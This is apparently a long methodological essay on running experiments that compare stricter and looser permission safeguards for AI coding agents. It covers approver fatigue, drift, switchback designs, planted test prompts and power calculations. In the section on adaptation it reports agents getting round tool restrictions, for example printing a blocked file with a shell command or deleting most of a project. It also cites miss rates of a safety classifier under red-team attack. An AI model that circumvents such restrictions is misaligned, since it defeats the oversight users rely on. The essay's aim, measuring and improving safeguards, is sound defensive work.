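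Approval fatigue mostly goes away when both configurations make every decision automatically. It returns wherever the session goes back to a person after repeated blocks, as it does in auto mode.

### When the arms share approvers

In the example, each arm had its own approvers. If both arms share a single queue instead, prompts from the stricter arm also tire the people who review the looser arm's actions. This is *spillover*, an effect of one arm's treatment on the other arm's results. Companies may still prefer a single queue because it is simpler to run and gives every approver the same mix of work.

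Suppose each approver on the same desk now covers 500 gated actions from each arm and gets 120 prompts per shift, 20 from the looser arm and 100 from the stricter one. The approver refuses an average of 10% of dangerous commands from either arm. Per million gated actions in each arm, approvers stop 900 dangerous actions in the stricter arm and 600 in the looser one, so the stricter configuration appears to prevent 300 more harms. If the company then adopts it for everyone, each approver gets 200 prompts per shift, and approvers stop only 720 dangerous actions per million gated actions. They would have stopped 1,020 if everyone had used the looser configuration, so the stricter rollout prevents 300 fewer harms.

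Network engineers have measured a comparable effect. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) describes an experiment that capped the bitrate of some traffic on shared internet links, which relieved congestion for all traffic. Uncapped traffic had 16% higher throughput on a mostly capped link than on a mostly uncapped one. The minimum round-trip time improved by 24% for capped sessions and 27% for uncapped ones, so comparing the two groups on one link would have missed almost all of this benefit. *Operational Dosage* (2024) examines how the same problem affects bias and statistical power in services with limited capacity, where a queue makes one person's outcome depend on how many others receive the treatment.

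The one advantage of a shared queue is that attention is the same in both arms, so a difference in fatigue doesn't distort the ratio, which is about +9% in the example. This figure describes the harm of extra blocked actions when approvers handle 120 prompts per shift. It doesn't predict what will happen when the load changes, so an operator can't use it alone to choose a configuration for the whole company.

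### Four sources of drift

Approvers can become more lenient over months, even if they start each day rested. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents on public GitHub projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points also left about half a comment fewer per review, while those with stable rates commented about as much as before.

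The rise in approvals looks more like habit than a general loosening of standards, because approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Yu and colleagues modeled each reviewer's decisions using both experience and the calendar date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for only 46%. But they didn't measure code quality directly, and if the agents improved, approving more of their work was reasonable. Reviewing a pull request also differs from answering an approval prompt, since the code isn't yet in use and the reviewer may have days to decide. Drift changes the experiment's block rates whether or not it is justified.

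Anthropic's reported approval rate for permission prompts also rose, from 93% in March to 97% in August. The rise doesn't clearly show drift, because Anthropic may have measured the two figures differently, and users who moved to auto mode in between no longer count toward the rate.

Users also add rules that let commands run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands, and this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run arbitrary code, which is nearly as permissive. At that pace, the share of users with any such rule would rise by about ten points during a ten-week experiment.

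In manual mode, users can write rules that exempt actions from the gate. If the stricter arm produces more prompts, its users have more reason to write these rules, which may gradually cancel the extra strictness. An operator who counts only gated actions would see fewer prompts and might miss harm from commands that no longer trigger one. The experiment should therefore log each rule with its date and count harm from all of an account's actions, gated or not. Comparisons within auto mode are less exposed to this problem, because auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run.

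Updates to the classifier are a third source. After Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave the classifier more context, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. An update can therefore be stricter overall and still loosen some decisions. Competitors' products also change quickly. Anthropic's comparison with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used versions from mid-July, and OpenAI had released a new version of Codex's automatic reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison on August 7. Updates to the agent's own model also change which commands reach the gate.

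Finally, users and agents adapt to the arm they are in. Zhong, Liao and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). User review was a contributing cause in 105, and in 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval. One user of the code editor Cursor switched off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 77 reports, restrictions on the agent's built-in tools didn't cover shell commands. An agent that can't open a file with its reading tool, for example, may print the contents with a shell command. Reports of failures can't show how often users loosen safeguards or agents work around them, but they suggest that both would be more common in an arm with more refusals.

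### How averaging hides the change

Operators often start an experiment with little traffic in the riskier arm and increase it if nothing goes wrong. If strictness drifts in the meantime, block rates averaged over the whole experiment can be badly misleading. In this example, the company handles a million gated actions every four weeks, and both arms become 1.5 points more lenient.

| | Share of actions in the looser arm | Block rate, stricter arm | Block rate, looser arm | First stage |
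|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4 | 10% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 point |
| Weeks 5–8 | 50% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| All eight weeks pooled | 30% | 2.46% | 0.75% | 1.71 points |

The first stage is one point in each period, but the pooled figure is 71% higher because most of the looser arm's actions come from the later, more lenient weeks and most of the stricter arm's come from the earlier ones. Pooling distorts the harm rates in the same way. If a new agent model made harm more common in week 5, part of the increase would appear in the pooled comparison as an effect of the looser configuration.

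Keeping the split constant prevents this error, but averaging the first stage across months can cause another. Suppose the first stage shrinks from 2.0 points in the first month to 0.2 in the second because approvers in the stricter arm stop reading the requests. The average of 1.1 points is correct for the two months together but wrong for each month alone. If the operator divides the second month's difference in harm by 1.1 instead of 0.2, the estimated harm per marginal action will be less than a fifth of what it should be.

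Leniency designs have a similar weakness, because an approver's strictness can change over time. One approver might block 4% of actions in the first half of the year and 1% in the second, while a colleague blocks 2% and then 3%. With equal caseloads, both average 2.5%, so they look equally strict over the year even though they differed by two percentage points in each half, in opposite directions. Salerno and colleagues warn tool designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, and the same warning applies to anyone who summarizes an approver's strictness in one number.

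### Short time blocks and scheduled switching

The simplest remedy for drift is to run both arms at the same time and compare them within short blocks, such as a day or a week. The operator estimates the first stage and the difference in harm in each block, then combines the blocks with fixed weights. A classifier update or a seasonal change in the work then affects both arms of a block alike. If accounts stay in one arm throughout, the operator doesn't need to reassign them, only to break down the results by date. The operator should start a new block whenever a model or rule changes.

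An operator can usually see within a week or two whether the arms are converging in strictness, but has to combine many weeks of data to estimate the harm. With 100,000 gated actions per arm each week and the rates from the earlier invented example, the first stage would be 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.06. The looser arm would have about eight more harms per week, with a standard error of seven.

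A change in block rates may also reflect a change in the agents' work. To check for this, the operator can keep a fixed set of logged actions, including the context the classifier saw, and run both configurations over it every week. If the results on the fixed set stay the same while the live block rates fall, the agents are probably attempting fewer risky actions. This doesn't work as well for human reviewers, who would remember the cases.

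Time blocks don't remove changes that the arms themselves cause. Approvers in the stricter arm will be more tired than those in the looser arm in every block. If the arms share an approval queue, that fatigue will still affect both.

To avoid spillover between arms, the operator can instead run a *switchback experiment*, which switches the whole desk between the two configurations on a random schedule. All traffic gets the stricter configuration on some days and the looser one on others, so the two don't compete for attention. However, one day's configuration can affect the next day's decisions, a problem called *carryover*. In simulated data from *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026), two treated periods in a row raise the outcome by 3.5, but one treated period next to an untreated one raises it by at most 1. An experiment that switched every period would therefore never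 measure the full effect.

The usual precaution is to leave a gap after each switch. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) recommends making the gap long enough for the first treatment's effects to fade, but cautions that time alone may not remove lasting changes in behavior. For approvals, a night's sleep may well reverse the decline the testers showed within a session, but it won't undo a habit built over months of reviews. An allow-rule created on a strict day also stays in force until the user deletes it.

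Switching also leaves few independent assignments. Twelve weeks of daily switching gives only 60 working days to compare, even if the desk handles a million actions. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) shows that the amount of usable data depends on block length and on how many initial periods the analyst excludes. Its main test is valid only if the analyst correctly specifies how long carryover lasts. Dropping the first two hours of each eight-hour day would discard a quarter of the data, and two hours might still not be long enough for carryover to fade.

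Several desks can switch on different schedules to provide more comparisons. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) proposes balanced schedules for this that also tolerate carryover. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* adjusts later assignments to balance the units' earlier outcomes and other characteristics. In its simulation, making these adjustments within blocks of time gave smaller errors than ordinary random assignment. However, the simulation assumed that carryover lasts only one period, which is optimistic for approvers who change their habits.

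### Separate pools and equal loads

To run both configurations at once, the operator can randomly assign approvers to two pools, one for each arm. The stricter arm's prompts then tire only its own approvers, and the comparison includes the fatigue that a full rollout would cause if each person's workload is realistic. The drawback is the small number of approvers. With ten in each pool, a few unusually careful people could account for the whole difference in harm. The analysis also has to treat approvers, rather than actions, as the independent units.

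Swapping approvers between pools every few weeks would even out these differences. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also recommends rotation, along with training in recognizing fatigue, but its reason for rotation is to protect approvers' attention. It is a position paper, so it doesn't measure how well rotation works. In an experiment, each swap also causes carryover, because approvers who leave the stricter pool keep their habits.

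The operator could also equalize the number of prompts each approver sees. In the review-desk example, with a limit of 40 prompts per shift, approvers in both arms would refuse 17% of dangerous commands, and the ratio would return to +14%. But the stricter arm would need five times as many approvers, and the result would apply only if the company kept that staffing after the experiment. Adding harmless prompts to the looser arm would be cheaper, but hard to justify, because it would deliberately tire the people who guard against real dangers.

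Equal loads don't guarantee equal attention either, because people may read less closely when danger is rarer. In the example, 15% of the looser arm's prompts are dangerous, compared with 4.5% of the stricter arm's. About a third of the commands in the browser game were threats, and players caught about two thirds of them. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session and caught 13.6% of them. The two groups differed in many other ways, so the gap is only weak evidence that rarity reduces attention.

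### Measuring attention with planted prompts

To measure approver fatigue, an operator can occasionally show approvers a dangerous command that can't run, as Anthropic did with its testers. The refusal rate for these planted prompts, broken down by arm and by the number of prompts already answered, measures attention directly. With 500 planted prompts in each arm, a difference between refusal rates of 17% and 8% would have a standard error of about two points, so the operator would almost certainly detect it. If each arm had 50 approvers who each saw one planted prompt a week, this would take ten weeks.

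The operator should draw the positions of the planted prompts at random before each shift and record which shifts ended too early to reach them. Every approver should get the same number of planted prompts per week. If the number rose with workload, approvers in the stricter arm would see more of them and might become more alert. Approvers in both arms may start watching for planted prompts once they know about them, which would make the company's review safer during the experiment than afterwards. Telling approvers immediately when they miss one would strengthen this effect.

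The choice of planted commands matters as much as their timing. Players in the scalex.dev game missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that went beyond the task, such as by reading stored credentials. They missed 64.7% of the threats hidden behind a familiar script name, `npm run analyze`, even though the history above the prompt showed what the script did. An operator who plants only disk-wiping commands will overestimate how well approvers catch leaks. Planted commands should resemble the real marginal actions in type and in how well they fit the task.

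The operator can also use the measured rates to correct the comparison. If approvers refuse 17% of planted prompts in the looser arm and 8% in the stricter one, the 720 dangerous actions stopped in the stricter arm correspond to 720 · 17/8 = 1,530 at the looser arm's level of attention, which matches the figure without fatigue. In practice, the operator would rarely know how many of the refused actions were dangerous, since none of them ran. The correction also assumes that fatigue reduces refusals of real and planted dangers in the same proportion. That assumption fails if approvers learn to spot the planted ones, because they will keep refusing those at a steady rate while letting real dangers through.

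## How much traffic is needed when harm is rare

Every planted prompt produces a result, so a few hundred of them can show that approvers are tiring. Measuring real harm takes far more traffic. In the invented example, roughly one gated action in 4,000 leads to harm, and most of those harms are unrelated to the difference between the arms. An operator should calculate the required traffic before starting, because an experiment that is too small exposes people to the looser arm without producing enough data to compare the two.

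### Actions per arm

With n gated actions in each arm, the looser arm should have n · [H(L) − H(S)] more harms than the stricter one, where H is again the number of harms per gated action. If harms are rare and independent, the standard error of that difference is √(n · [H(L) + H(S)]). A two-sided test at the 5% level treats a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to detect a true difference four times out of five, which statisticians call 80% *power*, that difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting it to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

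n = 7.85 · [H(L) + H(S)] / [H(L) − H(S)]².

Health researchers use the same formula to compare rates of illness. *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children*, for example, used it for a trial of chlorinated drinking water in Ethiopia. For 90% power, the constant rises to 10.5, as listed in *The experimental design of postmortem studies*.

| Scenario | Harms per million actions, stricter / looser arm | Actions needed per arm |
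|---|---|---|
| The invented example | 220 / 300 | 638,000 |
| The same with 90% power | 220 / 300 | 854,000 |
| First stage half as large | 220 / 260 | 2.4 million |
| Harms a hundred times rarer | 2.2 / 3.0 | 64 million |

Suppose a company has 550 users who each run ten sessions a week, with 40 gated actions per session. That makes 220,000 gated actions a week, so the first row would take about six weeks and the last about 11 years.

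Halving the first stage nearly quadruples the traffic needed, because the formula squares the difference in harm. J-PAL, a research center that runs randomized trials of anti-poverty programs, warns that experimenters often underestimate how much the first stage matters. The 2.4 million figure is also correct only if the remaining marginal actions are as dangerous as the ones the operator left out. In the three-arm version of the example, loosening the strictest setting halfway added only 24 harms per million, because the actions nearest the strict threshold were the least dangerous. Detecting that difference would take 6.3 million actions per arm, about ten times as many as the full step requires. A cautious first step therefore causes less harm per action but may need far more traffic than the operator has.

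Detecting a difference also takes less traffic than measuring it precisely. With 638,000 actions per arm, the operator can expect about 51 extra harms from 5,100 marginal actions. The 95% interval for the harm rate of marginal actions would then run from about 0.3% to 1.7%. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) recommends planning for a target interval width when the goal is to estimate the size of an effect rather than detect it.

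Deciding whether the stricter setting saves more time than it loses can take far more traffic than detecting that it prevents any harm. If it loses 400 hours of work per million actions and an average harm takes six hours to repair, it saves time overall only if it prevents more than 67 harms per million. If it actually prevents 80, distinguishing that from 67 takes 36 times as much traffic as distinguishing it from zero with the same power, or about 23 million actions per arm. Improving the estimate of repair time would probably take less effort than collecting that much traffic.

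### Actions that resemble each other

The formula treats every action as independent, so it underestimates the traffic needed when the operator randomizes whole sessions or deployments, where harms can cluster. For example, one vague request can send an agent in the wrong direction for an hour, and a company without backups will lose work in every bad deletion.

The *intracluster correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in harm that comes from differences between groups. In *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (2015), Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge give the standard correction, which multiplies the required number of actions by

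1 + (m − 1) · ρ,

where m is the number of actions in each group. For sessions of 40 actions with a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.78. The invented example then needs about 1.14 million actions per arm, or some 28,000 sessions. For deployments of 5,000 actions, even a correlation of 0.001 gives a multiplier of 6. The need rises to about 3.8 million actions, or some 765 deployments per arm, and very few operators have 1,530 deployments to randomize.

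The figure of 765 deployments is also correct only if the deployments are equal in size. If the standard deviation of their sizes is as large as the average size, a version of the formula for unequal groups raises the multiplier from 6 to 11, which brings the number needed to about 1,400 deployments per arm. Rutterford and colleagues note that this version overestimates the number needed in most analyses that use individual-level data.

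Operators will rarely know ρ in advance. *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes* (Pagel, Prost and colleagues, 2011) estimated it from five trials in low- and middle-income countries. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance of severe maternal morbidity* reports that their values for maternal deaths ranged from 0 to 0.00051, in groups averaging roughly 4,000 to 28,000 people. A value of 0.001 for agent deployments is therefore not obviously too low, but Pagel and colleagues caution that estimates for outcomes this rare are unlikely to be reliable.

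A correlation of 0.001 sounds negligible, but with about 260 harms per million actions it means that the standard deviation of deployments' harm rates is about twice their average. For rare outcomes it is easier to work with this ratio directly. It is called the *coefficient of variation*, k, and an operator can ask whether a particular value is plausible. If y is the number of actions per group, the number of groups per arm is

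c = 1 + 7.85 · {[H(L) + H(S)] / y + k² · [H(L)² + H(S)²]} / [H(L) − H(S)]².

Collecting more actions from each group shrinks the first term in the braces but leaves the second unchanged. At the company with 550 users, assigning accounts to arms gives 275 per arm. If all accounts had the same underlying harm rate, six weeks would be enough. With k = 1, the experiment would take 15 weeks. With k = 2, it would never reach 80% power, because it would need about 680 accounts per arm even with unlimited traffic.

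Comparing accounts within strata reduces k. Last month's mix of commands is probably more useful for forming the strata than last month's harms, since nearly every account will have had no harms. Giving each account both settings in turn would reduce k further, but the effects of the first setting could carry over into the second.

### Users who bypass the assigned setting

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without permission checks, which would dilute the difference between the arms of an experiment. It also reports that 62% of users have either used that mode at some point or turned off permission prompts for shell commands.

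If a quarter of users in each arm bypass their assigned setting, the configurations can affect only the other three quarters of the traffic, and the difference in harm falls from 80 to 60 per million actions. The required traffic rises to 1/0.75², or about 1.8, times the original figure, which is 1.13 million actions per arm. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* gives more extreme cases of the same rule. If nobody in the control group takes part in a program, the study needs four times the sample when only half of the treatment group takes part, and 100 times when only a tenth does.

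For agents, a factor of 1.8 is probably too low. It assumes that bypassing leaves total harm unchanged, but users who skip all checks also run the actions that both configurations would have blocked. If one in ten of those 12,000 actions per million would do harm, bypassed traffic causes 1,500 harms per million in either arm. These harms add noise without helping to measure the difference between the configurations, which raises the required traffic to about 2.5 million actions per arm.

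The operator can avoid most of this by excluding accounts that regularly bypassed checks in the month before the experiment. The remaining accounts then have to supply the original 638,000 actions per arm. The operator still has to count people who start bypassing checks after assignment.

Dividing the difference in harm by the first stage can reduce power further. *A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects* (2016) warns that the inverse-square rule treats the first stage as known, although the experiment has to estimate it. The loss may be greater for rare outcomes. In the simulations of *Practical inference for a complier average causal effect in cluster randomised trials* where 5% to 20% of people had the outcome, smaller trials with 80% power to detect a difference between arms had only 66% to 78% power to detect the effect on people who followed their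 assignment. An operator can test the difference in harm between the arms directly and divide only to describe its size. In the invented example, the division adds almost no uncertainty.

### The same precision for fewer harms

With a million actions per arm, the two-arm comparison estimates the harm rate of marginal actions to within about 0.56 percentage points and causes 80 extra harms. Most of the uncertainty comes from the roughly 440 harms that would have happened under either setting.

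If the operator can trace each harm to the action that caused it, those 440 no longer matter. It can release a random sample of N marginal actions and count how many do harm. For a harm rate h, the 95% interval is about

h ± 1.96 · √(h · (1 − h) / N).

With a harm rate of 1%, about 1,200 releases give the same ±0.56 points and cost about 12 harms.

An operator that can't trace every harm to an action may still know which session caused it. It can then exclude sessions in which the configurations never disagree and, in the rest, count only the harm after the first disagreement. Suppose each affected session has one marginal action followed by 20 gated actions, which cause harm at the stricter arm's ordinary rate. The operator then needs about 2,300 marginal actions in the looser arm.

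| What the operator counts | Marginal actions allowed | Extra harms | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm in both arms | 8,000 | 80 | Net |
| Harm after the first disagreement in a session | 2,300 | 23 | Net |
| Harm traced to released marginal actions | 1,200 | 12 | Gross |

All three rows reach ±0.56 points. Most of the saving in the last row comes from tracing harm, not from releasing actions one at a time. A looser arm with 150,000 gated actions would also contain about 1,200 marginal ones, and tracing harm from those would be just as precise. Releasing actions one at a time lets the operator stop after 1,200 and choose in advance which kinds of action to include.

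Both shortcuts require the operator to identify the marginal actions, so with human approvers only the comparison in the first row is available.

Harms are hard to trace to individual actions. Five sessions may have handled the same password before an attacker used it, and two changes that are harmless alone may together cause an outage. If the operator can trace only half of the harms, the estimated rate will be half the true one, however many actions it releases. The two-arm comparison also counts harms that can't be traced to a specific action, as long as someone notices them and knows which arm they came from.

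The number of harms an experiment causes depends on the relative precision it needs, not on how rare harm is. To estimate a low rate to within ±56% of its value, the operator needs about (1.96/0.56)², or 12, harmful releases. For ±20%, it needs about 96. If harm falls from 1% of actions to 0.01%, the operator has to release 120,000 actions instead of 1,200 to reach ±56%, but about 12 of them still do harm. Losing a dozen scratch files is acceptable, but to estimate how often a looser rule would let an agent destroy a production database, the operator would have to let agents destroy about a dozen of them.

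### When nothing goes wrong

For very serious harm, an operator hopes to see no cases. If the true rate is h and releases are independent, the chance of no harm in n releases is (1 − h)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when h is about 3/n, so after n harmless releases the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,200 harmless releases, the upper limit on the rate is 0.25%, and a limit of one in a million would require three million releases.

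The limit applies only to the kinds of action the operator released and to harms it would have noticed. If the operator records only 38% of harms, as in the payments example, the limit after 1,200 releases with no recorded harm is about 0.66%.

Even a low upper limit on how often a harm occurs offers little reassurance if one occurrence could outweigh all the other losses. Suppose that ordinary harms occur in 1% of marginal actions and take six hours to repair, for an average loss of 0.06 hours per action. Suppose also that a leak of all the company's customer data would mean a loss of 100,000 hours. After 3,000 releases without a leak, the leak rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, for an average loss of 100 hours per action. That is more than 1,600 times the measured loss from ordinary harms. Lowering the limit on losses from leaks to 0.06 hours per action would take five million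 releases without a leak. If 8,000 of every million gated actions are marginal, the operator would need 625 million gated actions.

In any realistic experiment, the average harm from marginal actions therefore depends on whether a disaster happens to occur. The looser setting appears to do little harm unless one does, in which case it looks terrible. The operator should report the average for ordinary harms separately and base decisions about catastrophic ones on other evidence, such as whether the agent has any access to customer data.

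### A vaccine trial built around one rare complication

Vaccine researchers have run very large experiments for the same reason. In 1999, the manufacturer of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield withdrew it because it caused about one extra case of intussusception per 10,000 infants. Intussusception occurs when one part of the bowel slides into the next, which can block it. *Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that the trials before licensing were too small to demonstrate the risk.

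Merck ran a trial of a different rotavirus vaccine it was developing, RotaTeq, to look for this complication. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008) describe the trial's design in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*. It involved about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries, half of whom received a placebo. *Robustness of the healthcare utilization results from the Rotavirus Efficacy and Safety Trial* reports that 68,038 infants received at least one dose of vaccine or placebo.

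The planners expected only about eight cases among the first 60,000 infants if the vaccine was safe. That was too few to show that the two groups had nearly equal risks, so they required the upper end of the 95% interval for the relative risk to be no higher than ten. Eight cases would meet this requirement if no more than four were in the vaccine group. After 60,000 infants the result didn't meet the requirement, so the trial enrolled another 10,000, as its design allowed. A trial of fixed size would have needed about 85,000 infants.

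Heyse and colleagues report that the risk was similar in the two groups. The trial still could not rule out a small increase, and monitoring after licensing found such an increase. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that RotaTeq and another newer vaccine, Rotarix, each cause roughly one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants, and concludes that the benefits far outweigh this risk. The planners' assumptions imply about 14 cases per 100,000 infants if the vaccine had no effect. Detecting three extra cases per 100,000 above that rate would take about 2.7 million infants in each group, by the formula for comparing two rare rates.

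The trial was much better at detecting a risk like RotaShield's, because most of those cases came within a week of a dose. The planners monitored that week separately, since few infants would fall ill in it by chance. In their simulations, the trial would have stopped early 85% to 91% of the time if the vaccine had RotaShield's pattern of risk. A safeguard experiment uses the same idea when it counts only the harm that follows a disagreement between two safeguard configurations.

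So few cases were expected that missing one or two could have changed the result. Staff contacted parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and completed safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. An operator that waits for users to report lost data would find a much smaller share of the harm.

### Counting something more common instead

Operators can reduce the traffic they need by counting a more frequent event that tends to accompany serious harm. One candidate is a near miss, an action that ran and could have done serious damage but happened not to. For example, an agent deletes a branch with a week of a colleague's unmerged work, but the colleague has a copy on a laptop. If near misses are ten times as common as harms in both arms of the invented example, about 64,000 actions per arm are enough to detect the difference.

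The operator has to define near misses using only actions that ran. Many security teams would also count a blocked deletion, but counting blocked actions would give the stricter arm more near misses simply because it blocks more. The safeguard's own risk score is also unsuitable. The looser arm allows higher-scoring actions by design, so its average score will be higher whether or not those actions do harm.

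Even when near misses are well defined, counting them all together can mislead if some kinds lead to serious harm more often than others. Suppose an operator is considering whether to allow certain deletions or certain uploads. The deletions would cause 100 near misses per million actions, with one serious loss for every 100 near misses. The uploads would cause ten near misses per million actions, with one serious leak for every five. The uploads would do twice as much serious harm, even though the deletions would cause ten times as many near misses. The operator should count each kind separately and use past incidents to estimate how often it leads to serious harm. Those estimates may be unreliable if the deletions newly allowed by the looser setting are in repositories without backups.

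Counting less severe harms can serve the same purpose. The operator could count all harms that score 3 or more on Anthropic's scale instead of only those that score 7 or more. If the looser arm has more harm at every severity level with enough cases to compare, it probably also has more harm at the severe levels where cases are too rare to compare. But this may not hold at the top of the scale. If both arms always block sending data outside the company, loosening the other rules may add many small losses but no leaks. Multiplying the number of small losses by the usual ratio of leaks to small losses would then overestimate the leaks that the looser setting causes.

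The rotavirus vaccines illustrate the opposite error. In trials before licensing, infants who received RotaShield had more fever, vomiting, diarrhea and bloody stools than those who didn't. In RotaTeq's early trials, fever and gut symptoms were about equally common in the vaccine and placebo groups. Someone who used these symptoms as a stand-in for intussusception would have rightly worried about RotaShield but wrongly concluded that RotaTeq added no risk. For agents, a large increase in near misses is likewise a good reason to abandon a looser setting early, but the absence of an increase is much weaker evidence that the setting is safe.

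## Limiting the harm: exclusions, stopping rules and methods that release nothing

An operator can reduce the harm from the looser arm by restricting which actions it releases, how many, and for how long. Each restriction means that some of the harm that blocked actions would have done goes unmeasured. Other methods release nothing, but they don't measure damage in the real world.

### Actions that stay out of the lottery

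The operator should first exclude irreversible actions. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines a side effect as reversible if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state from a recent snapshot without outside help. Sending an email, posting to a public channel and deleting a file from a remote store that the operator doesn't control are irreversible by this definition. Deleting remote branches is reversible only if the operator controls the server and has a recent snapshot.

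Excluded actions stay under the stricter rules in both arms, so they drop out of the comparison. If 1,000 of the 8,000 marginal actions in the invented example send data outside the company and cause 50 of the 80 extra harms, excluding them leaves 30 extra harms among 7,000 marginal actions, a rate of about 0.4% instead of 1%. The lower rate is correct for the remaining actions, but the experiment no longer measures irreversible damage, and preventing that damage is the main reason to have a safeguard.

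The operator can also release only actions that score just above the blocking threshold. *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (2024) suggests releasing fewer cases the further they lie from the threshold, as Manapat described for payments, and none beyond a fixed limit. For actions beyond the limit, the operator has only the wide bounds described earlier. Because the restriction relies on the risk score, a data leak that the classifier misclassifies as a doubtful file operation is still eligible for release.

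### Snapshots and delayed execution

Taking a snapshot just before each release lets the operator include some actions that would otherwise be too dangerous. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's workspace but can't undo network requests, calls to external services or changes to processes outside the workspace. If the workspace is itself a code repository, as in two of the 82 test tasks, the agent's commits and resets also stay in the repository's history.

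Restoring everything can also destroy other people's work. *EvoUndo* (2026) reports tests in which restoring a full snapshot erased later legitimate changes in all 300 attempts. A company that undid Monday's deletion this way on Wednesday would lose everything its staff saved on Tuesday. The operator should instead save only what the released action is about to change, such as the branches on a deletion list. The operator will probably have to build this itself, because the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that undoing external effects was even rarer.

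Undoing an action also limits what the operator learns from it. If the operator restores a deleted branch after an hour, people may not have noticed the loss yet, and the experiment won't show how much harm a permanent deletion would have done. If the operator waits for a complaint before restoring the branch, the experiment measures the harm of deletions at a company with good backups. That estimate is right for a company that will keep its backups but too low for one that won't.

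Actions that can't be undone can sometimes be delayed. *Cordon* (Dong, 2026) presents a system that holds an agent's external effects until it has checked the whole chain of steps behind them. In an experiment, the operator could hold each released email for an hour so that a reviewer could cancel the dangerous ones. But the operator can't observe what a canceled email would have done, so the reviewer's decisions reintroduce the selective labels problem.

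### Caps and a harm budget

A cap on releases per customer keeps one customer from bearing most of the harm. But with a cap of two a month, a customer with 200 blocked actions can have only two released, so the released actions underrepresent heavy users. Once a customer reaches the cap, their later blocked actions have no chance of release, and the estimate no longer covers them. The cap also hides cumulative harm, such as a series of small deletions that together break a project.

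The operator should also fix a harm budget before the experiment starts, as a number of harms or an amount of money. Suppose it releases single marginal actions and stops at the twelfth harm, on the 800th release. Dividing harms by releases gives a harm rate of 12/800, or 1.5%, which is slightly too high on average because the experiment always ends on a harm. Leaving out the final release gives an unbiased estimate of 11/799, or 1.4%. A budget of twelve harms also limits precision to roughly ±56% of the estimate, however much traffic the operator has.

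Late reports can cause the operator to exceed its harm budget. If it releases 200 actions a week and harms take 60 days to surface, about 1,700 actions will have run before the first report arrives. At a harm rate of 1%, they will cause about 17 harms, more than the budget of 12. To prevent this, the operator can count every release against the budget when it runs, at a pessimistic rate such as 2% (0.02 harms per release), and remove that amount if 60 days pass without harm. At that rate, no more than 600 releases can be pending at once.

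### Looking at the results early

To stop a harmful experiment early, an operator has to check the results while the experiment is still running. A conventional test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 if the operator checks once. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, because random variation can produce one at any check. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated surveys in which nothing had any effect. Testing after every tenth respondent, from the 100th to the 2,500th, raised the conventional test's false-alarm rate far above 5%.

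Group-sequential designs correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at early looks. A simple version, the Haybittle-Peto rule, stops a trial early only if the difference reaches about three standard errors. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* uses this criterion without a fixed schedule, since the exact number of looks matters little with such a high threshold.

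In a hypothetical example, an operator runs the two-arm experiment for six weeks with 110,000 gated actions per arm each week. If the arms are equally safe and harms are independent, each harm is equally likely to fall in either arm, so after n total harms the looser arm's lead (its harms minus the stricter arm's) has a standard error of √n. The operator stops early if the lead reaches 3√n, and otherwise applies the usual threshold of 1.96√n at the end.

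| Week | Total harms so far, stricter / looser arm | Looser arm's lead | Lead for an ordinary test (1.96√n) | Lead that stops the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 / 31 | 6 | 15 | 23 |
| 2 | 45 / 67 | 22 | 21 | 32 |
| 3 | 70 / 97 | 27 | 26 | 39 |
| 4 | 97 / 124 | 27 | 30 | 45 |
| 5 | 124 / 153 | 29 | 33 | 50 |
| 6 | 149 / 180 | 31 | 36 | 36 |

An operator using the ordinary test every week would have stopped in week 2 and declared the looser arm more harmful. After six weeks the difference isn't significant, although it could still be real. Checking the results five times before the end raises the false-alarm rate by at most 0.7 percentage points. If the looser arm had three times as many harms as the stricter one, the rule would almost certainly stop the experiment after the first week.

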